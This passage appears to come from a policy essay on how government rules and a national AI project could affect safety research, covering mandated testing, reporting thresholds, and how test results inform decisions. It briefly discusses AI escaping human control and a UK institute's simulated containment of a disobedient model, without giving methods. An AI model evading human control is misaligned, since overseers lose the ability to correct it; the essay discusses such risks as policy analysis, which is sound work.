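Government rules could also speed up safety work by requiring it. Suppose a project has 1,000 capability researchers and 50 safety researchers. New rules make the capability researchers spend 2 percent of their time on safety tests, which adds the work of 20 people. The same rules make the safety researchers spend a fifth of their time on paperwork, which removes the work of 10 people. Safety work rises by 20 percent and capability work falls by 2 percent, so the ratio of safety work to capability work rises by about 22 percent.

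This works only if the tests cover the right dangers. The 2023 executive order required developers to report their safety tests, but Hastings-Woodhouse points out that it did not specify which tests to run. She wants a state project to run regular tests and also have its staff report whenever a model shows a capability on a fixed list. The thresholds for reporting would be well below those for stopping, to give leaders some warning. No government has tried such a system on a frontier project, and she says better tests would first take a lot of research.

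Irving's account suggests that required tests would help most when developers agree on what a danger looks like and have built defenses that testers can try to break, as with jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon. People disagree much more about how AI might escape human control. When the UK institute began studying ways to contain a disobedient model, no developer had such defenses in place, so its researchers had to simulate them. Methods for giving an AI the right goals in the first place are harder still to test. Officials can require tests of existing defenses, but work on an AI's goals needs new ideas, which they can't order by a certain date.

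Test results also have to reach someone who can act on them. Transformer reports that the US center apparently tested Anthropic's newest models days before the Commerce Department's order took them offline in June, but that the results had little influence on the decision. No law requires officials or developers to consider the center's findings.

Barnett and Scher draw a similar distinction for different reasons. They rate the risk of misuse as low under an American national project and high if private development continues much as it is, because a single project could impose safeguards everywhere and keep dangerous models from spreading. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both cases. These are the judgments of two researchers who favor an international halt, but they fit what Irving says about testing. Government procedure would help most with dangers that people already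 know how to test for, and the project would still need researchers with the time, chips and access to work on the others.
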